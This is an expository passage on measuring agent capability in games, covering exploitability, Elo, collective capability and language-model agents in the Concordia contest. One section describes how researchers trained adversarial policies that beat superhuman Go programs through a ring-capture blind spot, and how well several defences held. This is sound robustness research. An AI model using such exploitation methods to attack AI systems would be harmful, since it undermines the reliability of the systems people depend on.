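Jean-Marc Alliot used move quality to compare chess champions from different eras, most of whom never played each other. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* reports his predicted results for matches between the champions in their best years. Carlsen ranks first and is predicted to score 52 percent against Vladimir Kramnik and 54 percent against Bobby Fischer. Alliot claims that his method predicts real match results better than Elo ratings do. If so, a player's moves contain information about strength that the results alone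 do not.

These ratings do not reward a player for the opponent's mistakes, but the opponent still affects them. A player will make more mistakes against opponents who steer the game into complicated positions than against those who play quietly. Regan and Haworth's model partly accounts for this by considering all the available moves in each position, so finding the only good move counts for more than choosing one of ten equally good ones.

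All of these methods need a machine that plays better than the people it rates. They also work only if each move is good or bad by itself, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors. A player who always chooses rock makes no mistakes when judged against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, and that player's share and percentile are both 1, because the weakness is in the strategy as a whole.

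### How much the worst opponent could win

Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. In a zero-sum game between two players, equilibrium play guarantees a certain expected payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of a strategy *σ* is

*v* − min *u*(*σ*, *τ*), where the minimum is over all the opponent's strategies *τ*

Here *v* is the value of the game for the player and *u*(*σ*, *τ*) is the player's expected payoff. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy guarantees as much as equilibrium play.

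Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability equals what the opponent's best reply earns, which depends on how the player divides the other half between paper and scissors.

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent's best reply | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Paper | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Rock | 0.50 |
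| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Paper | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | Rock or paper | 0.17 |

In the third row, for example, an opponent who always plays paper wins against rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, which averages 0.25. The player would be safest choosing scissors twice as often as paper, instead of equally often, because scissors beats paper, the opponent's best reply to frequent rock. That would limit the opponent's average to 1/6, the lowest a player who plays rock half the time can guarantee.

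The tester did not have to choose opponents or weights for the calculation, because the formula includes every possible opponent. This is its main advantage over using the heaviest loss in Lanctot and colleagues' tournament as a measure. Greenberg lost very little to any of the other programs there, but none of them was designed to beat it. An opponent with a copy of Greenberg could run the copy to see what Greenberg was about to play, and would win every round in which Greenberg's choice was not random.

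Exploitability is in the same units as the payoffs, so it doubles if the stakes double. To compare it across games, a tester has to scale it, for example by dividing it by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. It is also much less meaningful with three or more players, because equilibrium play doesn't guarantee any particular payoff when opponents can form alliances.

Finding the worst opponent is easy when there are three moves and very hard in most games people play. The tester has to work out the best reply in every possible situation, allowing for everything the strategy might do next. Bowling, Burch and colleagues did this for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015). A player in that game can face about 3 × 10¹⁴ different situations. Their program, Cepheus, needed about 900 core-years of computation. They then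 calculated that even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per hand. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the same calculation is impossible there.

Testers can still find a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is, since it is at least as exploitable as the amount any one opponent can win from it on average. Lisý and Bowling did this for poker with unrestricted bets in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017). Their opponent looked for a good reply using a simple rule about how the rest of the hand would go. It showed that several leading programs could lose more per hand than a player who folded every time, although those programs did well against one another. But a lower bound again depends partly on which opponents the testers choose, so if a search finds no weakness, the strategy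 may be sound or the search may have been poor.

A strategy with low exploitability does not necessarily win much, as RandBot's break-even play against RockBot shows. Equilibrium play does better in games where opponents can make moves that are bad against everything. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, a "dud" that loses to the other three. Someone who plays the dud a fifth of the time and rock otherwise would lose 0.2 per round on average to a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally. A player who had noticed the habit would always choose paper and win every round. An equilibrium player therefore gains when opponents make such mistakes, which happens often in poker and chess, but it doesn't try to exploit their habits.

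### The superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Researchers have looked for such weaknesses in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Computer programs have played better than the best humans since the late 2010s, and KataGo, a free program, is among the strongest.

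In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It learned much as KataGo had, by playing a very large number of games and adjusting its neural network to favour moves that led to wins. But KataGo had practised against itself, while the adversary played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained the adversary against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

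The first successful adversary exploited the way Go games end. It left a few stones in areas that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed without removing them. The game ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used for computer Go, those areas did not count for KataGo. Human amateurs could easily beat this adversary. Some Go players objected that KataGo would have won these games under ordinary human rules, so the result seemed to depend on a technicality.

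Nobody could dismiss a later adversary's wins this way. This adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it, which decided the game. KataGo kept evaluating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a search setting that made KataGo superhuman, and 72 percent even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

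The weakness extended beyond one opponent and one program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help. The adversary also won a few percent of its games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against them. All three programs had probably failed to learn how to judge ring-shaped groups, which rarely arise when such a program plays itself.

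Researchers can try to train away a known weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of doing so in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained a new adversary against each defended program.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add positions from the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other, for nine rounds | 81% |
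| A vision transformer, a different type of neural network, replaces KataGo's | 78% |

The search settings differed, so the table does not show which defence was best. Some defended programs resisted the earlier attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had apparently learned to recognize particular examples but not the general principle, which a human player can grasp after seeing a few games.

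### How the definitions rank KataGo and its adversary

KataGo has a much higher average payoff than its adversary, because it beats almost every person and program while the adversary does well against very few. This holds for most populations of opponents a tester might choose. If KataGo won 3 percent of its games against such adversaries and every game against other opponents, its average would fall below one half only if adversaries made up more than half of the opponents.

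KataGo's share of the attainable payoff depends on its opponent. The share is close to 1 against a human professional but at most 0.03 against the adversary, because a perfect player could beat the adversary every game and a terrible one would lose every game. A tester who takes the lowest share, as Sourbut and colleagues do for their upper bound, would conclude that KataGo is barely capable.

A definition based on prediction rates the adversary as more capable than KataGo, whereas average payoff gives the opposite ranking. The adversary contains a copy of KataGo's network and can predict KataGo's moves well, while KataGo does not foresee the attack. However, the researchers gave the adversary this model of KataGo, and the adversary cannot use it to play well against anyone else.

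Game Intelligence depends on when the reference machine detects the danger. The obvious machine for judging Go is KataGo itself, which has the same weakness as the player. Suppose it rates the adversary's play as bad and gives KataGo 0.99 expected points just before the collapse, with the adversary's losses at 0.49. If the evaluation falls to 0 after one of KataGo's moves, KataGo has a game point loss of 0.99 and a raw score of −0.99, while the adversary scores 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. If it falls after one of the adversary's moves, the machine records a loss of −0.99 for the adversary and none for KataGo. KataGo then scores 0, having lost without a recorded mistake, and the adversary scores 1.5. Neither calculation identifies KataGo's actual mistakes, which came much earlier, when the ring was still safe. A rating based only on moves would have the same problem, and might rate the adversary as weak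 in the games it won.

Exploitability detects the weakness, but it hardly separates KataGo from a beginner. In Go without draws, one side can always win with perfect play. If a program has that side and plays imperfectly, some sequence of moves beats it. If the program also never varies its play, an opponent who knows its replies in advance can use that sequence every time. The program's exploitability is then the full difference between a win and a loss, the same as a beginner's. A human champion's would presumably be close to that too.

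In practice, these players differ in how hard it is to find a strategy that beats them and how long that strategy keeps working. The researchers could train an adversary for as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Nobody can do that with a human champion, who would tire of the games and would probably stop building large rings after losing a few.

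## Whether greater capability brings higher payoffs

Jia and colleagues prove, with a game small enough to check by hand, that a player who gains an option can end up worse off. More capable agents therefore don't always earn more. This makes the choice between the two families of definitions important, because measuring payoffs and comparing strategies can rank agents differently.

### Earning less with more options

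In the game, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |

At the lower of two capability levels, player 1 can choose only the top row. Player 2 then earns 2 from left and 1 from right, so it chooses left, and player 1 earns 1. At the higher level, player 1 can choose either row. The bottom row gives player 1 one point more than the top row in either column, so player 1 will choose it. Player 2 expects this and chooses right, where it earns 2 instead of the 1 it would earn from left, and player 1 earns 0.

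Neither player makes a mistake, and the game has no other equilibrium. Player 1 could promise to stay in the top row, but player 2 would have no reason to believe it, because if player 2 chose left, player 1 could earn 2 by breaking the promise. Player 2 doesn't profit from the change either, since it earns 2 at both levels.

Player 1's share of the attainable payoff even rises when it has both rows. It then plays the best response to right, so its share is 1. With only the top row, its share would be 0 if the tester counted the bottom row as attainable, because top is the worse reply to left.

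Player 1 loses only because player 2 changes columns. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, extra options cannot lower a player's best achievable payoff, since the old options are still available. If player 2 had stayed in the left column, for instance because it didn't know that player 1 had gained a row, player 1's payoff would have risen from 1 to 2.

Extra options also cannot hurt a player who commits first. Jia and colleagues point to the Stackelberg game, in which a leader announces a strategy before the others choose theirs. The others respond only to the announced strategy, so the options the leader gave up make no difference. In the example, if player 1 leads and announces the top row, player 2 chooses left and player 1 gets a payoff of 1, whereas announcing the bottom row leads player 2 to choose right and gives player 1 a payoff of 0. Player 1 therefore announces the top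 row and gets as much as it did without the bottom one. The announcement has to be binding, or it would help no more than the promise.

Having more strategies also cannot lower a player's equilibrium payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. Equilibrium play earns a player the most it can guarantee, and a player with more strategies can still guarantee whatever it could before. Jia and colleagues' game is not zero-sum. The two payoffs add up to 3, 2 or 0 depending on the cell, so one player can lose without the other gaining.

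### The tyranny of the weak

Being able to adapt can also hurt a player. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) study a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning and one that can use only finite automata, the machines with a fixed number of states described earlier. They prove that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever automaton the other player uses. In some games, the bounded player can exploit this to "blackmail" the unbounded one.

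The dominant strategy exists because the match never ends and payoffs are long-run averages. The unbounded player can take as many rounds as it needs to work out how the machine behaves, without lowering its average, and then play the best response. But because the unbounded player will predictably adapt to any machine, the weaker player can act as the leader who commits first, picking the machine whose best response suits the weaker player most.

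The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, uses a version in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the weaker player picks the following machine, which starts in the "demand" state.

| State | The machine's move | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
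|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Defect | Go to reward | Stay |
| Reward | Cooperate | Go to demand | Go to penalty |
| Penalty | Defect | Go to demand | Stay |

An opponent that always defects earns 1 per round. One that always cooperates alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. One that defects in the reward state earns 4 for that round, but must then cooperate twice against a defecting machine to reach the next reward, so it averages only 4/3. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating in every round, which gives the machine an average of 3.5. A larger machine could defect in nearly two-thirds of the rounds and raise its average towards 3.67, as long as the opponent still averaged slightly more than the 1 it would earn by always defecting.

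The unbounded player would do better here if it were less capable. Suppose it could only play tit-for-tat, and the weaker player knew this. The weaker player's best machine would then keep cooperating, and both players would earn 3.

Gilboa and Samet's proof covers only connected machines, which can get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang explain that this excludes "vengeful" strategies, which may punish a single early action forever. If one possible opponent punished an opening defection forever and another punished opening cooperation forever, no first move would be best against both. Fortnow and Whang extend the result to all finite automata by allowing a grace period. They compare the unbounded player's strategy only with strategies that make the same moves during that period.

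Learning how a machine works can take a very long time. One of Fortnow and Whang's machines resembles a combination lock. It defects until the opponent has played a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects, which gives the opponent a payoff of 4 per round. If the machine has *n* states, the sequence has *n* − 1 moves. For any search method the opponent uses, some machine of this size will limit the opponent's payoff to at most 1 in each of the first 2^(*n*−1) rounds. With 21 states, that is more than a million rounds. The advantage of unlimited reasoning may therefore never appear in a match of realistic length.

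In matching pennies, by contrast, the number of rounds needed grows much more slowly with the size of the machine. A player who can predict the machine's coin earns 1 by matching it, whether it shows heads or tails, so the machine cannot reward or punish the player. In the prisoner's dilemma it can, because the most a player can earn in a round is 4 if the machine cooperates and 1 if it defects. A weaker player can put pressure on a stronger one only if its moves change how much the stronger one can earn.

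The weaker player has no such power in any repeated zero-sum game. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unbounded player can push the long-run payoff of the weaker player, a finite machine, down to what that machine could guarantee for itself. A large but limited advantage may help much less. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) shows that when two machines in a zero-sum game both grow without limit, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if the size of one machine is a polynomial of the size of the other, such as its cube. The machines could start with a thousand and a billion states and keep growing by this cubic rule, and the larger one would still have no advantage in the limit.

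### Whether such losses count against strategy-based definitions

The main argument for comparing agents by their strategies was that a more capable agent could earn as much as a less capable one by copying it, if opponents treat the two alike. In Jia and colleagues' game, Player 2 chooses left against a player with one row and right against a player with two, so the more capable player cannot get the other's payoff by copying its move. Similarly, an unbounded player can play tit-for-tat but cannot easily convince a weaker player that it will never do anything else.

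Other people may treat a capable player worse because they know what it can do. Suppose members of a large community meet in pairs for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). The community publishes a random half of the results, and members cooperate with anyone who has no published defection against a member in good standing. Everyone knows that one member can foresee which results will stay secret. That member loses nothing by defecting in those rounds, so anyone who cooperates with it averages 1.5, while anyone who defects averages 3. If members do not hold defections against this player against one another, they will all defect when they meet it, and it will earn 1 per round while the others earn 3.

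Calling an agent more intelligent because of these payoffs would be a strange use of the word. The player with one row, or the member without foresight, would count as the more intelligent, and anyone could make player 1 more intelligent by taking away a row. A utility-based definition that averages over many games would reduce this effect, but how much depends on the weight the tester gives to games in which opponents know what the agent can do and react to it.

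Another response is that the more capable player still lacks the ability to commit. If player 1 could bind itself to the top row, it would earn 1 even with both rows available. But the ability to commit can also do harm. In the game of chicken, a driver who can throw away the steering wheel gains if the other driver can't, but if both can, they may both do it and crash.

The examples therefore refute one step in the argument for strategy-based definitions, that an agent able to do more will earn at least as much, but they do not refute the definitions themselves. Jia and colleagues' capability transfer function, for example, does not require the payoff to rise with capability. A player with more strategies can still count on earning at least as much against opponents who do not know about the extra strategies or do not react to them. This condition holds in many contests with strangers but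 in few long relationships.

### When everybody becomes more capable

An extra ability can also help its owner and harm others. In Gold and Mines, the game about path segments described earlier, an extra segment may let a player avoid a mine, which raises that player's payoff by 0.6 and leaves the other's unchanged. Or it may let the player reach a gold site that the other player had alone, which raises the first player's payoff by 0.4 but lowers the other's by 0.6, so their total falls by 0.2.

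Yang and colleagues study how this total, which they call social welfare, changes when all players are equally capable and their capability rises together. They call a game capability-positive if the total in the worst equilibrium at each capability level is at least as high as in the best equilibrium at the level below. They begin with road networks in which every road has the same delay function. All such networks are capability-positive only if the delay does not depend on how many drivers use a road. If the roads cause any delay, greater capability helps in at least one network. When the delay varies with the number of drivers, the effect of greater capability depends on the network.

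One of their constructions has an upper and a lower route, with a road that cuts across between them. Suppose there are two drivers, and a road takes one minute for a driver alone or a minute and a half each when both use it. If each driver's program can contain only one instruction, the drivers take different routes of ten roads each and arrive after 10 minutes. With two instructions, a driver can cut across and use only seven roads. In one equilibrium, both drivers cut across, share all seven roads and arrive after 10.5 minutes.

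Yang and colleagues obtain an exact formula for a version of Gold and Mines with two players and two lines. Each line has *M* mines and *M* + 1 gold sites in alternating order. A gold site pays 1 to a player who takes it alone and *ρ* to each player if they share it, where *ρ* is less than 1/2. A mine has a negative payoff *μ*, and both players may use up to *b* segments. If *μ* lies between −2 + *ρ* and −*ρ*, all equilibria have the same total payoff:

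*W*(*b*) = (2*M* + 1)(1 + *μ*) + 2(1 − *ρ*) + (2*ρ* − *μ* − 1)*b*, if *b* ≤ 2*M* + 1

*W*(*b*) = (4*M* + 4)*ρ*, if *b* ≥ 2*M* + 2

Up to 2*M* + 1 segments, each further segment changes the total by 2*ρ* − *μ* − 1. Between them, the players avoid one more mine, which is worth −*μ*, and share one more gold site, which then yields 2*ρ* in total instead of 1. If *ρ* is 0.2, sharing a site costs 0.6, so the total rises when a mine costs more than 0.6 and falls when it costs less. With ten mines on each line, the totals are:

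| Cost of a mine | 1 segment each | 11 segments | 21 segments | 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8.8 |

The total payoff always drops at the end because no mines are left to avoid. With 21 segments, each player still leaves one gold site to the other. The 22nd segment lets each player take that site too, so each gains 0.2 there and loses 0.8 on the site it used to have alone.

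Capability also widens the gap between what the players achieve and what they could achieve under a central planner. With one segment each, they do as well as they would under a planner. With 22 each, a planner could send only one player to each gold site for a total payoff of 22, while the equilibrium total is 8.8. The gap widens even where mines carry a large penalty and the players' total payoff rises at first. Yang and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to two opposing effects. More capable players improve their payoffs in ways that do not affect others, such as avoiding mines, and in ways that do, such as taking gold the other player already has.

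In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the competitive effect alone is enough to leave more capable players with lower payoffs. Individual capability, measured as a player's share of the attainable payoff, is 1 for each of two defectors and 0 for each of two cooperators, yet the defectors earn 1 each and the cooperators earn 3 each.

Even random mistakes can help a group. In Sourbut and colleagues' driving example, two cars that always take the motorway each earn 3 because of congestion. If each car instead takes the beachfront by mistake one time in ten, both still take the motorway on 81 percent of trips. They take different roads on 18 percent of trips, averaging 4, and both take the beachfront on only 1 percent. Each car's average payoff is then 3.15, so two cars with an individual capability of 0.9 earn more than two with a capability of 1.

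### Capability as a group

Sourbut and colleagues therefore add a second measure, collective capability, for how well agents overcome their selfish incentives. It is the largest *δ* between 0 and 1 for which

*w* ≥ *w*(*ε*) + *δ* × (*w*\* − *w*(0))

- *w* is the average payoff that the agents achieve.
- *w*\* is the highest average payoff that any strategies could give them.
- *w*(0) is the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium.
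- *w*(*ε*) is the average payoff in the worst outcome in which every agent falls short of a best response by no more than its own individual capability allows.

When all the agents have an individual capability of 1, *w*(*ε*) equals *w*(0), and collective capability is how far their average payoff has moved from the worst equilibrium toward the best possible average, as a fraction of the whole distance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst equilibrium gives an average of 1 and the best possible average is 3. Two players who average 1 therefore have a collective capability of 0, and two who average 2.5 have 0.75. The definition does not specify how agents achieve a higher average, which they might do through commitments, communication, norms or institutions.

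Sourbut and colleagues intend individual and collective capability to vary independently, but in the prisoner's dilemma this depends on how individual capability is interpreted. If both players play best responses, both defect, and their collective capability cannot be above 0. Both measures can be 1 only if individual capability describes how each agent would respond on its own, not what the two do together.

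The formula also cannot distinguish cooperation from luck. The two cars that make mistakes average 3.15. The worst permitted outcome is still 3 and the best possible average is 4, so the formula gives them a collective capability of 0.15, even though they have done nothing to coordinate.

Rearranging the definition limits how much the agents can lose compared with the best possible average:

*w*\* − *w* ≤ [*w*(0) − *w*(*ε*)] + (1 − *δ*) × (*w*\* − *w*(0))

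The part in square brackets comes from individual mistakes, and the rest comes from a failure to cooperate. Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem extends this to the agents' principals, the people they act for. It adds one term for agents whose preferences differ from their principals' and another for differences in how much weight the two sets of payoffs give to each party.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss from failing to cooperate can be almost as large as the whole range of payoffs in a game with two players and two moves, even if both agents have an individual capability of 1 and exactly the preferences of their own principals. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agents might earn 99 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 100 and the other agent 0. Defecting is the best response to either move, so each agent defects, as its principal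 would want it to in its position. Both end up with 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98 percent of the range.

It doesn't help much if the agents nearly agree with each other. A further result of theirs covers a family of games in which the agents' preferences become almost identical as the number of moves grows, yet the loss still approaches the whole range. The traveller's dilemma shows how this can happen. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one also gets a bonus of 2, and the other pays a penalty of 2. Both players want the lower number to be high, and the bonus is comparatively small. But the best reply to 100 is 99, which earns 101, the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2 and earn 2, although they would earn 100 each if both named 100.

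In simulations by Sourbut and colleagues, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures (individual and collective alignment, and individual and collective capability). They varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games at each step, with about ten possible outcomes per game. Alignment mattered more than capability here, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern also held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limits on the loss became looser.

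These simulations test the mathematics more than they test agents, because no programs played the games. The researchers listed the outcomes whose average payoff was consistent with the chosen levels of capability and took the mean. Raising collective capability removes the worst outcomes from that list by definition, so the mean was bound to rise.

### Cooperation among people and language models

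Experiments suggest that intelligence can help groups of people cooperate when they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups of people with higher or lower intelligence who were otherwise very similar, and found that intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run. In an earlier version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then rose to almost full cooperation in the groups with higher intelligence and declined in the others.

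This fits the game, because in repeated play even a selfish player may have to weigh an immediate gain against later losses. Suppose each player gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, and that the opponent cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of 12, and one who always defects can expect 5 + 3 = 8. If the chance of another round were only 25 percent, the totals would be 4 for cooperating and about 5.3 for defecting. The higher-intelligence groups may have been better at recognizing when cooperation pays, though they may also have been better at carrying out a plan consistently.

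The result supports a link between capability and payoff more for groups than for individuals. Each person played with others from the same group, so more intelligent people also had more intelligent partners. The comparison between groups does not show whether an intelligent person would earn more than less intelligent partners.

Knowing about a difference in ability can even reduce cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. This made cooperation less common in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players placed less trust in partners of lower ability. They also used the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. When the difference between the two players' payoffs was small, disclosure disrupted coordination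 because more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. In both games the more able players changed their own behavior, whereas in the imaginary community described earlier, others shunned the gifted member.

The Concordia Contest of 2024 tested how well language models cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in many environments to achieving them with many partners, emphasizing goals that benefit everyone involved. All 25 competing teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the surrounding code, which could add a memory, calculations or a procedure for making decisions.

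The agents took part in text-based simulations of five kinds of situation. They haggled over prices, arranged to meet friends at a pub, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played reality-show games such as the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In "resident" scenarios, most of the population were copies of the tested agent. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority and had to adapt to what the others were doing. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organizers used 14 others for the final evaluation.

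The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is a scenario's lowest possible score and 1 is its highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent", and most did about as well as it or worse. Before the contest, the organizers had labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario was labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline.

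These scores are weak evidence of what current language models can do, because Gemma 2 was a small model even at the time and sometimes failed to produce any relevant output. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so some agents may have fitted those scenarios too closely instead of learning to cooperate in general. But because every team used the same model, the contest shows that the code around a model can affect how well it cooperates.

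### Lack of ability or different aims

Agents may fail to cooperate because they are unable to or because they want different things. To separate these causes, Sourbut and colleagues' framework introduces an ideal average, which is the average payoff if every agent could get its favourite outcome at once. For the two cars, the ideal average is 6, since each would like the motorway to itself. The best possible average is 4, and the equilibrium average is 3. The gap between 6 and 4 comes from conflicting aims, because the cars cannot both have the motorway to themselves. Better cooperation, such as taking turns using it, could close only the gap between 4 and 3.

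Sourbut and colleagues also discuss a stricter view. On this view, agents that defect in a true prisoner's dilemma are not failing at anything, because defecting is the only sensible thing to do. Agents that were better at cooperating would have avoided the game, for example by signing a contract beforehand. Sourbut and colleagues do not adopt this view for their measure because it includes the agents' ability to cooperate in the payoffs, which makes it impossible to distinguish that ability from what the agents want.

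The contract suggests a test, in which an observer offers two players a binding agreement to cooperate. Players who care only about their own payoffs should sign, because they would each earn 3 instead of 1. A player who cares only about outscoring the other gains nothing by signing, because the players tie whether both cooperate or both defect. Without the offer, both kinds of player defect, so their moves look the same. If players sign and then cooperate, they had lacked a way to commit themselves. If they understand the terms and still refuse, their aims more likely explain why they defect.

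The organizers of the Concordia Contest dealt with the question of aims by designing most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding and using opportunities for mutual gain. Some agents still made selfish decisions, which might suggest different aims. Smith and colleagues also found agents that became distracted, lost track of their goals, or departed from the strategy written in their code. These failures point to a lack of ability, at least in the underlying model.

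Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment fits neither explanation well. Telling players about one another's intelligence changed what they expected of their partners, and a player who expects a partner to defect has good reason to defect first, even if both are able and well disposed. The information did not make players less intelligent, and there is no obvious reason for it to have changed how much they valued their payoffs.

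## Whether agents that play each other can be ranked in one order

Organizers of competitions usually assume that every agent is trying to win. They use the results to give each agent a rating, a single number that ranks it against all the others. Ratings also let people compare agents that have never played each other. But ratings work only if the results fit on a single scale, and in many games they do not.

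### How Elo turns results into ratings

Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system for chess, and some leaderboards of language models now use it too. As Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, the predicted probability that player *i* beats player *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

After each game, player *i*'s rating changes to

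*r*ᵢ + *η* × (*S* − *p*)

Here *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the step size *η* is usually 16 or 32. If a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, Elo predicts that the first player will win with probability 0.64. With a step size of 32, a win adds about 11.5 points to that player's rating and a loss removes about 20.5. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If the first player wins 64 percent of these games, the rating changes cancel out on average.

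Over many games, the ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Elo therefore applies the average-payoff definition, counting a win as the payoff and weighting each opponent by how often the agent meets it.

The Elo system assumes that one number per agent is enough to predict every pairing. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76 percent of their games. Actual results need not be additive in this way. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. The first two results imply only 57 percent for the third, so no ratings can fit all three. The order A, B, C is still correct, and only the predicted win rates are wrong. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes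 real-world games in general as transitive but not additive.

### Cycles and copies

Agents that play rock-paper-scissors have no single correct ranking. Suppose one agent always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Each wins half of its games, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts that each pairing is even, although the same agent always wins it.

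Adding a second agent that always plays scissors changes the averages of rock and paper, even though the original agents play as before. Rock beats both scissors players and loses to paper, so its average rises to two thirds. Paper beats only rock, so its average falls to one third. Each scissors player averages one half if games between them count as draws. If all pairs meet equally often, the Elo ratings settle with rock about 92 points above scissors and paper about 92 below. Under these ratings, rock should beat paper 74 percent of the time, but it always loses.

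Copies can also distort ratings when there is no cycle. In the example with A, B and C, Elo fitted to one of each predicts that A will beat C about 78 percent of the time. Lanctot and colleagues find that with ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63 percent, even further from the true 90 percent. Someone could add copies to promote a favourite, but copies also arise by accident when developers enter several versions of one program.

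### Separating skill from cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues first split the results into a transitive part, which a single rating can express, and a cyclic part, which it cannot. They convert each win probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because Elo's assumption then becomes simple addition. A certain win would have infinite log-odds, so suppose each winning move wins 99 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of 4.6.

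| | Rock | Paper | Scissors 1 | Scissors 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| Paper | 4.6 | 0 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| Scissors 1 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors 2 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transitive part of a pairing is the difference between the two agents' averages, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. For rock against paper, the transitive part is 1.15 − (−1.15) = 2.3. The actual value is −4.6, so the cyclic part is −6.9. Without the second scissors player, all the averages would be 0 and the results would be entirely cyclic. Elo can predict every pairing correctly only when the cyclic part is zero for every pairing.

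To predict cyclic results as well, Balduzzi and colleagues give each agent two or more extra numbers. In the simplest version, agent *i* has a rating and a pair (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), and the prediction uses the difference in ratings plus *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. If rock, scissors and paper are spaced evenly around a circle, in that order, this added term favours the winner in every pairing.

They tried this on eight Go programs, including seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Two of those versions formed a cycle with an older program, Zen. One used a value network, which judges positions, and the other used a policy network, which proposes moves.

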